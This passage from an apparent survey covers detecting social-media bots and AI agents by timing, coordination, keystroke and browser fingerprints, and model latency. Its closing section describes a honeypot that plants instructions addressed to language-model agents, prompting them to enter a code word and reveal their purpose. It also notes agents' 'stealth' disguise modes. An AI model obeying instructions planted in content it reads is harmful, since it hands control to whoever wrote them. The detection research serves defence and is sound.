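In 2013, researchers at Imperial College London also separated accounts by timing alone, and found that bots' timing was more random than people's. This doesn't fit well with a rule that irregular timing means a human. If people's activity is bursty, as the previous section described, random timing lies between that of a clockwork bot and that of a typical person, so a single cut-off between "regular" and "irregular" can't pick out both clockwork and random bots.

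The Imperial researchers' third category was accounts managed by groups, such as a company's press team. Discover Magazine quotes their finding that personal accounts were busiest at 9 p.m., while managed accounts posted mostly between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., with a dip at noon. A press team keeping office hours is therefore fairly easy to tell from one person tweeting at home, but these patterns don't show whether the team schedules its posts.

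### Bots that broke the rules

The studies so far mostly relied on researchers to decide which accounts were bots. Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2021) had stronger evidence in *Characterizing Retweet Bots*. Another researcher, Golbeck, had posted deliberately dull tweets from an account with no followers and bought retweets for them. Elmas and colleagues could still download the histories of 862 accounts that delivered those retweets, and they compared these accounts with 27,622 that earlier studies had labelled as human.

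The bots typically waited about an hour between retweets. Only 1.25% of their retweets came within a minute of the original tweet, compared with 4% for people. On their busiest day, 16% of the bots posted more than 50 times, compared with 42% of the people. Some researchers had treated 50 tweets a day as a sign of automation, but applying that rule to each account's busiest day would have flagged a much larger share of people than of bots.

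The bots did match one traditional expectation. The number of tweets a bot posted each day varied much less than the number a person posted, with a standard deviation of about 5 tweets compared with 19 (variances of 21 and 370). The sellers may have set waiting times or daily limits, or orders may have come in at a steady rate.

In *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet*, Echeverria, Besel and Zhou (2017) found a much larger group of more than 500,000 bots, created in February and March 2012 to send spam. The bots tweeted 4.74 times on average, almost always within two minutes of creation, and then never again, so they had hardly any rhythm to measure.

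An ordinary burstiness score (B) would miss this pattern of five tweets followed by years of silence. Five tweets leave only four gaps, so B can't exceed about 0.27. The formula also leaves out the silence after the last tweet, because no later tweet ends that gap. If the five tweets came at equal intervals, the account would score −1, the score for perfect regularity. Chu and colleagues' entropy measure wouldn't apply either, since it needed more than 100 tweets.

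Echeverria and colleagues searched for accounts that posted at least three tweets in their first hour and none afterwards. Some people also try a new service and don't come back, so the researchers added further criteria: a creation date within a specific two-month period, a particular posting source, and tweets that mostly contained links or mentions of other users.

Because timing was part of the botnet's definition, it can't be used to measure how accurately timing identifies bots. But other evidence suggests that the accounts were bots. About 99% had no followers, which was not part of the definition, and nearly all of their links through one popular shortening service led to two destinations.

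Wu, Ye and Mou (2023) found in *BotShape* that ordinary users posted heavily in the first week after registration and then kept posting. Bots mostly stayed silent until the third week, and many reduced their posting or stopped after about six months. The retweet bots that Elmas and colleagues studied became active years after their accounts were created, in some cases because someone had hijacked the accounts. These differences make it difficult to write one rule for how a bot's activity changes over the life of its account.

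*BotShape* found that bots and ordinary users differed in how many tweets they posted at each hour of the day. Ordinary users posted most at 5 a.m. and least at around 11 a.m., while bots posted most at 5 p.m. and least at 6 a.m. The share of accounts active in each hour was similar for both groups and nearly constant through the day, probably because the records cover years, and over that time most people will have posted at least once at almost any hour.

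Wu and colleagues don't give a time zone. If their timestamps were in Universal Time, a peak at 5 a.m., which seems strange for ordinary people, would be at 9 or 10 p.m. in California. The two curves might then differ because the bots or their operators were on a different continent from the people. Chu and colleagues, who used local time, found that bot activity was nearly even around the clock, with a slight drop late at night.

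### How much timing added

By the mid-2010s, many detectors used timing as one of hundreds of features. The best known, Botometer, scored Twitter accounts on how much they resembled bots. *Online human-bot interactions* describes a system with more than 1,000 features, covering an account's friends, the content and sentiment of its tweets, its network and the timing of its activity. Other features may have produced a high score from such a system, so the score alone does not show that an account's timing resembles a bot's.

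*On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets* allows a more direct comparison. The researchers labelled about 10,000 tweets by hand, based on the text of each tweet and the user's earlier ones. On roughly 5,000 of them, a classifier made 27 errors using the text and basic account details, and 26 when it also used 11 features from each user's history, including entropy and the minute-and-second test.

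The timing measures recognised periodic bots, but these could usually be identified from their text already. Weather bots, for example, use the same words in every forecast. The comparison somewhat favours text, because the labels came from reading the accounts' text.

In one case, the classifier missed a bot that posted about tourist attractions exactly every eight hours. The bot's timing scores clearly indicated automation, but its other features looked human enough that the classifier put the chance of automation at 48%, just below the cut-off.

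Wu and colleagues reported a bigger benefit, with an average accuracy of 98.52%. They used the number of tweets per day, week and month since registration, along with daily and weekly rhythms. Most of the accounts in their data were bots, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. Their largest dataset had 9,263 bots and 1,083 people, so a program that called every account a bot would be right about 89.5% of the time.

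One of the study's classifiers seems to have simply flagged every account when it used only account statistics such as follower counts. Its accuracy was 89.54%, and both this and its other reported score match those of a program that flags everyone. Adding timing patterns raised its accuracy to 98.93%, but raised the best classifier's accuracy by only about one percentage point, from 98.19% to 99.17%.

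Even that point may not hold for other bots. Wu and colleagues took their labels from a collection that Cresci and colleagues published in 2017. They split the accounts at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, so bots from the same campaigns would have ended up in both sets. The test shows that the classifier could recognise other members of groups in its training data.

### Where the labels came from

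A detector can look accurate because it relies on the same assumptions as the people who labelled the data. Elmas and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people labelled accounts as retweet bots partly because the accounts had posted many times in a short period. A detector that measures posting speed would do well on those labels but would probably miss many of the bots whose retweets Golbeck bought, because those bots posted slowly.

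Elmas and colleagues also checked the labels that a classifier had assigned in an earlier dataset. Of the 797 accounts in that dataset that had sold retweets, the classifier labelled 664 as bots and 133 as humans, so it missed about 17%.

But the label "human" was partly right for these accounts. Most appear to have belonged to real people before someone took them over, and 33 of the owners tweeted that they had been hacked. Nearly all the retweeting happened between March and August 2017. Elmas and colleagues recommend that datasets state the period a label applies to, because an account can be run by a person one year and by software the next. This matters especially for timing, since a measure calculated over an account's whole record mixes the person's activity with the software's.

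Another common approach was to take labels from existing detectors. Shevtsov and colleagues collected tweets about the 2020 US election and kept an account if two detectors, Botometer and BotSentinel, both classified it with high confidence as a bot or both as normal. They also counted suspended accounts as bots. From about 1.3 million accounts, this left 4,569 bots and 7,267 normal users, less than 1% of the total and presumably the easiest to classify.

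Their classifier, which combined timing with many other features, had an AUC of 0.98 on accounts it hadn't seen. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen normal user, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The result mostly shows that the classifier could imitate the two tools, including any mistakes they shared. Botometer may be one source of mistakes, since Elmas and colleagues reported that it consistently classed inactive accounts as bots.

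When Shevtsov and colleagues trained versions of their classifier on other researchers' data and applied them to the election accounts, the AUC dropped sharply, to about 0.61. Those versions used profile statistics and no timing, so the labels may not explain the whole drop.

They also compared their labels with Twitter's decisions six months later. By then, Twitter had suspended 51% of the accounts labelled as bots, and another 34% had been removed. For normal accounts, the figures were 1.9% and 6.3%. However, 2,389 of the 4,569 bots (52%) had received that label because Twitter had suspended them, so the comparison supports the labels less than it appears to.

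Buying the bots' services, as Golbeck did, avoids much of this circularity for the bots, but Elmas and colleagues still had to rely on other people's labels for the human accounts. They also warn that their bots came from particular sellers, and that other sellers might run theirs differently.

### What the data left out

Even correct labels don't help if the timestamps are incomplete. Twitter's free 1% sample was especially unsuitable for measuring the gaps between posts. Suppose an account posts exactly once an hour and each post has a 1% chance of appearing in the sample. By the formula for an agent that acts on only some of its wakings, the CoV of the sampled posts is √(1 − 0.01), or 0.995, so a perfectly regular account would look random. Elmas and colleagues had only this kind of sample for their suspended bots, and they acknowledge that it limited their analysis of those accounts'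 timing.

The sample wasn't random either. *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* explains that Twitter chose tweets by the millisecond at which they arrived. The researchers ran an account that tweeted exactly every 42 seconds for several hours. Its tweets kept arriving at nearly the same millisecond of the second, outside the window that Twitter sampled, so none of them appeared in the sample. If they had arrived inside the window, a large share would have been included. A study based on the sample could therefore miss most accounts that tweet at fixed intervals and greatly overrepresent a few.

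Account histories were better, but they only went back 3,200 tweets. For an account that tweets 50 times a day, that covers about two months.

The end of free access made both kinds of data harder to get. It also affected Botometer, which relied on Twitter's interface to fetch information about each account. Researchers have continued to reuse old datasets. *Bots Don't Sit Still* (2025), for example, examines how promotional bots change over time, using 2.8 million tweets from 2,615 accounts, with data ending in 2021.

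## Timing shared by many accounts

The tests described so far examine one account at a time, so they fail if an operator makes each account look human. A second group of methods checks whether several accounts act at about the same time more often than expected by chance, however human each one looks. A program that runs 300 accounts can space each one's actions irregularly and keep it inactive at night, but it may still start them all on the same job at about the same time.

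### How often strangers coincide

If two unrelated accounts each post 20 times a day, at random and never twice in the same minute, there are 20 × 20 = 400 ways to pair a post from one with a post from the other. Each pair has a 1 in 1,440 chance of sharing a minute, because a day has 1,440 minutes. The accounts therefore average 400 / 1,440 ≈ 0.28 shared minutes a day, and have at least one on about one day in four.

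The probability that they share exactly k minutes is:

P(k) = C(20, k) × C(1,420, 20 − k) / C(1,440, 20)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Summing P(k) for k ≥ 10 gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, so two accounts that post in ten or more of the same minutes in a day are almost certainly not posting independently and at random.

Shared timing can have many innocent explanations, because people don't post at random over 24 hours. A large platform also creates many chances for coincidence, since a million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. The table shows both effects.

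| | Posts spread over 24 hours | Posts within the same 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two accounts share 3 or more minutes | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Pairs expected to do so among a million accounts | 1.1 billion | 22 billion |
| Chance that two accounts share 10 or more minutes | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Pairs expected to do so among a million accounts | 0.002 | 86 |

Three shared minutes are worthless as evidence on a platform of that size. Two accounts are about 55,000 times more likely to share ten minutes if both are online during the same eight hours, which is enough to produce dozens of matching pairs of unrelated accounts every day.

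### Allowing for small delays

Counting shared minutes misses some near-coincidences. Posts at 12:00:59 and 12:01:01 are two seconds apart but fall in different minutes. DeBot, a system that Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen introduced in 2016 to find bots on Twitter, deals with this by tolerating short delays. It works roughly as follows:

1. DeBot turns each account's record into an activity series, which gives the amount of activity in each short interval. Most of the entries are zero.
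2. It converts each series into short codes, designed so that two series that differ only by a small delay will probably get the same code. Accounts that share a code are candidates for a match, which avoids comparing every possible pair.
3. It measures the "warped correlation" between candidates. Suppose one account posts at 09:00:01 and 09:14:30, and another at 09:00:03 and 09:14:31. A second-by-second comparison finds no match. Warping shifts or stretches parts of one series slightly before comparing them, so both posts line up.
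4. It groups the highly correlated accounts and reports them as bots.

DeBot assumes that people can't keep their activity closely synchronised for long. It needs no labelled examples, so it avoids the errors people make when labelling accounts. Its developers reported a precision of 94%. *On-Demand Bot Detection and Archival System* reports that DeBot collected more than 710,000 bots between August 2015 and February 2017. If the precision stayed at 94%, about 43,000 of those accounts were not bots.

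Precision also doesn't account for the bots that DeBot missed. DeBot can't detect a bot that runs alone, however regular its timing, because no other account's activity matches it. It would miss the tourist-attraction bot in the previous section, which posted exactly every eight hours, unless a second account posted at the same times.

### Requiring a shared target

Accounts under common control are often only loosely synchronised. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) suggests that the reason is economic, since attackers have a limited number of machines and their customers want a certain number of likes or followers by a deadline. The accounts therefore work on the same job within the same few hours, but not in the same second.

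A window of hours is useless by itself. The two random accounts above would have about 33 pairs of posts a day within an hour of each other. SynchroTrap, the system that Cao and colleagues built at Facebook, therefore counts two actions as a match only if they also have the same target, such as a page that both accounts liked, or come from the same internet address. It then scores each pair of accounts over a period such as a week:

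similarity = matched actions / (actions by A + actions by B − matched actions)

If two accounts each follow 50 people on Instagram and 40 of those actions match, their similarity is 40 / 60, or 0.67. SynchroTrap links the pairs that score above a threshold and treats each set of connected accounts as a group. Two dissimilar accounts can end up in the same group if both resemble a third. Facebook's security team reduced false positives by ignoring groups of fewer than about 200 accounts, because almost every account in the larger groups turned out to be malicious.

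In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Security specialists inspected random samples of these accounts and confirmed at least 99% as malicious for each type of activity. Facebook's existing detectors for page likes, Instagram follows and logins had missed between 76% and 98% of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught. Cao and colleagues don't estimate how many malicious accounts escaped both SynchroTrap and the existing detectors.

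An account labelled "malicious" may also have been used by its real owner. Of the accounts that installed rogue apps, the specialists found that attackers had obtained 43% through malware and 21% by tricking the owners, while 29% were fake. So about two-thirds were probably mixed accounts, used by both a real owner and an attacker. These percentages are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that the sample was very small. Facebook allowed for shared use by cancelling only the actions that matched those of the rest of the group.

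### Comparing patterns of delay

SynchroTrap had access to internet addresses, which outsiders don't see, but *RTbust* needs only the public timestamps of tweets and retweets. Mazza and colleagues collected all the Italian retweets from two weeks in June 2018, almost 10 million, so they avoided the gaps in Twitter's 1% sample. They kept the 63,762 accounts that averaged between 2 and 50 retweets a day. This excluded the busiest accounts, which were openly automated.

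People mostly retweeted within minutes. When they scrolled down a feed and retweeted several tweets in a row, the delays grew, because the newest tweets came first. Some suspicious accounts almost always retweeted within seconds. Others worked in sessions of equal length and retweeted only tweets posted after the session began. Still others went through old tweets in long, systematic runs.

The researchers did not program these patterns into the detector. A neural network compressed each account's two-week record into eight numbers, and a clustering algorithm looked for groups of accounts with very similar numbers. The detector labelled accounts in a group as bots and all others as human, on the theory that people's habits vary too much to form tight groups.

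On about 1,000 accounts the researchers had labelled by hand, half of them bots, the detector had a precision of 93% and a true positive rate of 81%. When they replaced the eight numbers with 12 conventional measures, including the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between retweets, precision fell to 53%, close to the 51% that calling every account a bot would have scored. The full sequence of timestamps was therefore informative for this task, but summary statistics of the kind used to judge single accounts were almost useless.

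The 93% figure is probably too high, because Mazza and colleagues chose the detector's settings using the same labelled accounts on which they tested it. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since an earlier study cited in *RTbust* found that people recognised only about 24% of sophisticated bots.

The detector also found two groups that nobody had labelled. One had 44 accounts that mostly retweeted two car brands and a motoring site. The other had almost 300 accounts that promoted an Italian pop singer. The researchers inspected both and concluded that they were botnets. This is easy to believe of the car group, whose accounts had no real profile pictures and posted only retweets and images. It is less clear for the singer's group, because devoted fans also retweet the same singer at similar times, and one of the two accounts the group retweeted has a name that means the singer's "army".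 The group's strange patterns of delay are better evidence of automation than its members' shared interest in the singer.

### When real people act together

Breaking news and live events make strangers post at the same time. If two football fans each write ten of their 20 daily posts during the same half-hour of a match, the expected number of minutes in which both post is 10 × 10 / 30 ≈ 3.3 for that half-hour alone, 12 times what it would be for the whole day if they spread all their posts randomly. The fans may also share the same video of a goal, so requiring a common target does not rule out these coincidences.

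A longer record helps distinguish a brief coincidence from lasting synchrony. Suppose the two fans each post 120 times that week and match ten times, all during the football. SynchroTrap's formula gives them a similarity of 10 / 230, or 0.04. Two accounts that match on 100 of their 120 posts score 0.71. DeBot relies on the same distinction. A minimum group size is less helpful, because a major event can easily lead more than 200 people to post at the same time.

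An analyst can also estimate how often accounts would post in the same second or minute if people were only reacting to the same news. The analyst keeps the number of posts each account made in every ten-minute period, shuffles the exact times within those periods, and counts the coincidences again. Repeating this many times gives the number of coincidences to expect. If the actual posts coincide far more often, the news does not fully explain their timing.

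Researchers can also measure false positives directly. *TeleTwin* (2026) sets up a test in which artificial campaigns run alongside up to 195 ordinary Telegram channels that discuss a crisis. For each detector, the researchers choose the cut-off that catches 80% of the campaign channels, then count how many ordinary channels on each political side it wrongly flags. Channels on one side may react to the same events and repeat the same sources, so a detector could learn to recognise their politics instead of coordination.

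None of these corrections fully accounts for people who coordinate on purpose. Activists who agree to post at 18:00 every Friday aren't bots, but their timing will match week after week, and no ordinary news event will explain it.

### Campaigns written by AI

Similar wording once helped distinguish campaigns from crowds, because the accounts in a campaign often posted nearly the same text. Language models can now write a different version for each account. *Lost in Transformation*, by Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, explains that this particularly affects methods that track clusters of similar messages over time, because simple similarity measures no longer group the messages together.

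The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes more than 1,000 fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites. It reports that the accounts' coordination made them detectable, while the best available text classifiers could not tell them from human accounts. But this coordination included replying to and retweeting one another, so it isn't evidence that timing alone would have been enough to detect them.

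Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, combines text, timing and topic. The study has three stages:

1. Grimme used GPT to write artificial messages, mixed them into real social media data, and tested several detectors on individual messages. One based on the language model RoBERTa did best.
2. The next stage grouped the detector's results by time window, user and topic, to look for small campaigns. On artificial campaigns, where the right answer was known, this recovered clear patterns.
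3. Grimme then applied the method to real data from the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content, along with coordinated activity across users, time windows and emerging topics.

Grouping messages by topic and time helps because a detector is unreliable on one short message. If it wrongly flags 5% of human messages, a single flagged post is weak evidence. If people wrote all 20 messages posted on one topic in one hour, it should flag about one. If it flags 15, either many of the messages are AI-written or something about the topic is causing false flags, such as a press release that many people are quoting.

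The artificial campaigns are good evidence that the method can find campaigns like those Grimme built. The election result is weaker evidence, because nobody knows which of those messages came from campaigns. By 2024, more people were using AI to write their own posts, and they would naturally use it on the day's main topic. That could produce clusters of AI-written text that nobody organised.

*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), a study of the same election, classifies accounts as coordinated or not and tests separately for AI-generated text. Its text detector had a precision of 87% to 97% on posts from several platforms. Even a correct result would show only that AI wrote the text, not that an AI agent ran the account.

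### Common control and common schedules

When accounts that share targets stay synchronized over time, that is good evidence of common control, and often better evidence than any measure of a single account. But as with a single account, the timestamps don't show whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent controls them. The same uncertainty applies to the comment farm that Li reported on Moltbook.

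With AI agents, even common control is harder to infer, because many run the same software with the same default settings. If two unrelated agents use OpenClaw's default 30-minute heartbeat and their owners started them at random times, there is a 1 in 30 chance that they wake in the same minutes. If they do, and their schedules don't drift, they have 48 wakings a day in common. If each agent posts on one waking in eight, both post on 1 in 64 of these, so they post in the same minute 0.75 times a day on average. That is 30 times the 0.025 expected from two accounts that each post six times a day at random.

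These two agents would reach ten shared minutes in about two weeks even if their owners had no connection. Among 1,000 such agents, each would have about 33 others on its schedule. A test that assumes random timing would wrongly flag thousands of pairs as coordinated, so the right comparison is with unrelated agents on the same heartbeat. It would be much more suspicious if agents kept choosing the same obscure targets, or all changed their schedule at the same moment without a software update to explain it.

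## Tests in which the true identity was known

Most of the studies so far had to infer which accounts were bots. Some researchers avoided this by running the software and recruiting the people themselves, or by reading enough of a conversation to judge who was human. Their tests mostly use finer timing, such as seconds between chat messages or milliseconds between keystrokes. They show whether software is acting, and sometimes whether that software is an AI agent. None of them compared agents acting on their own with agents that a person prompted at each step, so they provide no error rate for detecting autonomy.

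### Four kinds of chat bot

In *Measurement and Classification of Humans and Bots in Internet Chat*, Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues studied Yahoo's public chat rooms in August and November 2007, when spam bots were common there. They collected 1,440 hours of logs and spent about 100 hours reading and labelling them. They labelled users as human if many of their replies were specific and intelligent, and as bots if they lacked such replies, repeated similar phrases, or posted links to spam and malware. They labelled users "ambiguous" if they wrote incoherently, in other languages, or hardly at all.

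The labellers did not use timing as a criterion, so a timing test that agrees with their labels isn't just reproducing their rule. But the labels depended on programs in 2007 being unable to hold a conversation, and a language model would easily pass as human under the same criteria.

The researchers found 14 types of bot, and Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues (2011), in *Humans and Bots in Internet Chat*, later raised the number to 16. The original study sorted them into four groups:

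- Periodic bots posted on a fixed timer, with typical gaps of about 40, 105 or 160 seconds.
- Random bots varied the delay. Some used 40, 64 or 88 seconds, and others used any delay between 45 and 125 seconds.
- Responder bots replied to certain messages, such as those ending in a question mark. Their gaps had a heavy tail, like people's, because people's messages set them off.
- Replay bots copied phrases from other users to seem human, but posted them on a regular timer.

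Despite their name, the random bots acted at fairly regular intervals. Their delays were spread evenly between 45 and 125 seconds, which gives a mean of 85, a standard deviation of about 23 and a CoV of 0.27. This is well below 0.5, the cutoff under which Li treats the CoV as a sign of an autonomous agent on Moltbook.

For each sample of 100 messages, the researchers calculated the entropy and entropy rate of the gaps between messages, then did the same for message lengths. They used the first half of the human logs to choose cut-offs that about 1% of human samples would fall below, and tested them on the second half. The table combines both months and gives the number of samples each test flagged as a bot.

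| Samples | Entropy of gaps | Entropy rate of gaps | Entropy of message lengths | Entropy rate of message lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic bots (172) | 172 | 172 | 138 | 128 |
| Random bots (177) | 177 | 158 | 41 | 14 |
| Responder bots (30) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 30 |
| Replay bots (40) | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| People (1,713) | 7 | 11 | 7 | 11 |

Timing worked very well on bots that used timers but almost completely failed on the responder bots. Message length caught the responder bots because they built their messages from templates, which left a pattern in the order of long and short messages. Message length missed the replay bots, whose messages varied in length as much as the human messages they copied.

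Like the responder bots, some AI agents post in reply to other users. On this evidence, an entropy test of timing would probably miss many of these agents. Message length may not reveal them either, because unlike the bots, they don't need templates.

Together, the four tests wrongly flagged 17 of the 1,713 human samples, or 1%. This error rate is per sample of 100 messages, not per person. Someone who writes 2,000 messages produces 20 samples, and if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 18%. The real risk is probably lower for most people and higher for a few, such as those who mostly write short messages.

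The tests are also slow. A bot that averages 85 seconds between messages takes about 2 hours and 20 minutes to send 100. A text classifier needed only 25 messages, but it missed most new bots. When trained on hand-labelled logs from August, it caught only 14 of 51 periodic samples and 1 of 40 replay samples from November. A version trained on bots that the entropy tests had identified caught every bot sample and mistook one human sample for a bot. Timing therefore helped to find new bots, which the text classifier could then recognise faster.

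### Players and a game bot

In *Battle of Botcraft* (2009), Gianvecchio, Wu and colleagues knew more directly which activity came from people and which came from a bot. They recorded 30 people playing the online game World of Warcraft for a total of 55 hours, and ran a popular bot called Glider for 40 hours in ten configurations. Their software checked the keyboard and mouse about 64 times a second.

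Glider often pressed keys faster than people did. Of the gaps between its key presses, 16.2% were shorter than 0.1 seconds, compared with 3.2% for people. Its gaps also clustered at 1 second and 5.5 seconds, probably because it used timers to check its character's position. It also held keys down more briefly than people did. Of its key presses, 36.9% lasted less than 0.12 seconds, compared with 3.9% for people.

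The researchers trained a neural network to classify four actions at a time and took a majority vote of nine classifications. Each decision therefore needed 36 actions, or about 40 seconds of play. The system identified the bot in 99.8% of decisions and never misclassified a person.

The perfect score for people slightly overstates the system's accuracy, because the researchers chose the number of votes and the cut-off using results from the same recordings. With eleven votes instead of nine, the system would have got about 0.1% of its decisions about people wrong.

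Much of the evidence was also unrelated to timing. Besides how long each action took and how fast the mouse moved, the network used the path of the mouse and which key or button the player pressed. Glider moved the mouse in a perfectly straight line 81.7% of the time, compared with 14.1% for people.

Gianvecchio and colleagues then tried the network on a different bot in another game, Diablo 2. Without retraining, it recognised the bot in 86.4% of decisions and mistook none of the five human players for bots. Some differences between people and game bots evidently carry over between games, although the researchers adjusted the cut-off to get the best result on the new recordings.

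### Agents in a web browser

An AI browsing agent uses an ordinary web browser to carry out tasks such as booking a flight. A website's owner can record the agent's keystrokes, scrolling and mouse movements, as the game study did for players.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students. Each agent and student booked a flight, shopped for keyboards and replied to a forum thread on a website built for the study. Each agent completed about 1,000 sessions. Four of the agents could type one key at a time, and the table gives their average times in milliseconds.

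| | Gap between keys | Time each key was held |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Manus | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Browser Use | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Skyvern | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Students | 120.4 | 97.5 |

The students' average gap was more than 12 times the slowest agent's, and their timing varied far more. The other three agents, ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet, pasted their text. Claude for Chrome normally filled in a whole field at once and typed only when the forum task's instructions required it.

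Even timings recorded in milliseconds don't exactly match those produced by the agent's software. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds between keys and holds each key for 1 millisecond, but the website recorded gaps of about 5 milliseconds and holds of about 10. Wang and colleagues think the browser delayed some keystrokes and then processed them in a burst. The same agent might therefore have a different typing rhythm on a slower computer.

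The researchers trained a classifier to recognise people and each of the seven agents. They report its F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.999 when the classifier used typing, scrolling and mouse movements, 0.82 when it used technical details of the browser and computer, and 1 when it used both.

The combined classifier used more than timing. Its most informative feature was whether the visitor pasted any text, followed by how much the mouse's path curved. The typical time a key was held and the typical gap between keys came third and fourth. Unlike people, none of the agents moved the mouse continuously, and the pointer jumped to whatever they clicked. This difference in mouse movement matters for people who paste in an answer they wrote elsewhere, because they leave no typing rhythm to measure.

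The classifier did much worse on tasks it had not seen. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser details raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97. Confusing one agent with another also lowers these scores, so they don't show how often the classifier mistook people for agents.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, compared six agents (AutoGen, Browser Use, Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern) with people and traditional web crawlers. They used four types of evidence: the timing of requests to the website, how the visitor set up its encrypted connection, the headers it sent with each request, and its behaviour on the page. A simple decision tree using all four types classified all the agents, people and crawlers correctly.

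Kang and colleagues found clear differences in request timing between the agents, but the perfect score doesn't measure how much timing contributed. The classifier also performed much worse early in a visit, with an F1 of a little over 0.6 after three requests. At that stage, the technical traces were more useful than behaviour because the visitor had done so little.

AI agents can be identified accurately without timing data. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) deliberately used only what a website can learn from a single request. They recorded 1,383 visits by people, older automation tools and six AI agents (OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern).

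| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Internet address and network provider | 59.6% |
| Set-up of the encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| Address and connection together | 80.6% |
| Browser details, such as screen size and permissions | 93.1% |
| All of these together | 99.3% |

Agents running on a person's own computer were hard to recognise from network evidence because they shared the computer's internet address and often had the same connection set-up as its normal browser. Browser details still distinguished them. The "stealth" modes that some agents offer often made them easier to recognise, because the disguise produced combinations of details that real browsers rarely have. For example, Crawl4AI reported an older browser version than the one it was using.

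The human visits in this test came from only two Linux laptops, so the 99.3% may not hold for the much wider range of computers people use. Fayolle and colleagues suggest adding behaviour to the technical evidence in future work, and the typing results above support this.

These results are of little use to anyone outside the company that runs a website, because a public forum usually shows when a post appeared but not how long the writer held down each key. An agent that posts through a programming interface, without opening a browser, produces no keystrokes.

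### How long a language model takes to answer

Response latency is easier to observe because chat services and servers often record when each message arrives. An AI agent's latency depends on how its language model processes tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model can read many tokens at once but writes them one after another, so writing usually takes much longer per token.

An agent may also go through several steps of reading, writing and using a tool before it answers, and each step adds time. Roughly:

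latency = waiting time + the sum over all steps of (tokens read / reading speed + tokens written / writing speed + tool time)

For illustration, suppose an agent uses a model that reads 5,000 tokens a second and writes 50, though real speeds vary widely. The agent receives a 500-token message, about 375 English words, along with 4,500 tokens of standing instructions, and writes a 100-token reply.

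| What the agent does | Reading | Writing | Tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies directly | 1 s | 2 s | – | 3 s |
| Searches the web first, then replies | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 1.5 s | 6.5 s |
| Writes 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, then replies | 1 s | 22 s | – | 23 s |

In the second row, the agent writes a 25-token search request, then reads its original 5,000 tokens again along with 2,500 tokens of results.

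A person who reads 250 words a minute and types 40 would take about 90 seconds to read the same message and nearly two minutes to type the reply. Both the person and the agent take longer with more text, but the agent is much faster. A three-second reply to a long message is therefore strong evidence of software, provided the reply addresses the message's content and nobody could have prepared it in advance.

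The pattern could in principle also separate a language model from a simple script. The model's delay grows with the number of words it writes, while a script takes about as long to send a stored sentence of ten words as one of a hundred. But a script can imitate the pattern. One of the responder bots on Yahoo already had a typing-speed setting that made longer replies take longer.

There is some evidence that timing differs between models. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Lugoloobi and colleagues that identified which of 14 models was running a browsing agent. The study used the agent's actions as well as the timings that a website recorded, so timing may have contributed little to the result.

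Faster models make these differences harder to see. At 500 tokens a second, writing the reply takes 0.2 seconds instead of 2, so network delays or slow tools can easily hide whether it was long or short. A faster model is also harder to tell from a script, though even easier to tell from a person typing by hand.

Waiting is a bigger problem for interpreting latency. If an agent asks its operator to approve each reply, most of the latency is the time the operator takes to notice the request and answer it. An agent on OpenClaw's default 30-minute heartbeat, with nothing else to wake it, will see a new message 15 minutes late on average, so the few seconds it spends writing hardly affect the delay. Latency is therefore most informative in a live exchange, where the agent has a reason to answer at once.

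### A trap for AI hackers

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used latency in exactly this kind of exchange. A honeypot is a server that looks vulnerable so that attackers will break in and researchers can watch them. Reworr and Volkov, of Palisade Research, wanted to know how many of these attackers were AI agents. They planted instructions that only a reader who understands English would follow:

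1. An attacker who logs in sees a message addressed to a language model, asking it to enter the command "cat8193" before continuing. Another version says the command needs a key, which is the name of the first US president.
2. If the attacker enters the right command, the server asks for more, such as a poem about the attacker's original purpose. This is an attempt to make an agent reveal its instructions.
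3. The researchers check how quickly the attacker responded.

They chose the time limit by testing their own agents, which ran on OpenAI's model GPT-4o and typically answered within 1.7 seconds. Human testers needed several seconds to read, think and type. Most ordinary attack scripts also responded within 1.7 seconds, so speed alone could not separate scripts from AI agents. The two tests work only in combination:

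| | Responds within 1.7 seconds | Responds more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the planted instruction | Probably an AI agent | A person or a slow AI agent |
| Ignores it | Probably a script | No clear answer |

Over about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempted interactions. Eight attackers followed the planted instruction, which made them potential AI agents. One had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, so it only just passed the speed test. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands, and the researchers thought it was more likely a person who had followed the instruction.

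By December 2025, the dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three that had passed both tests. The 14 came from seven internet addresses, so some may have been repeat visits by the same attacker.

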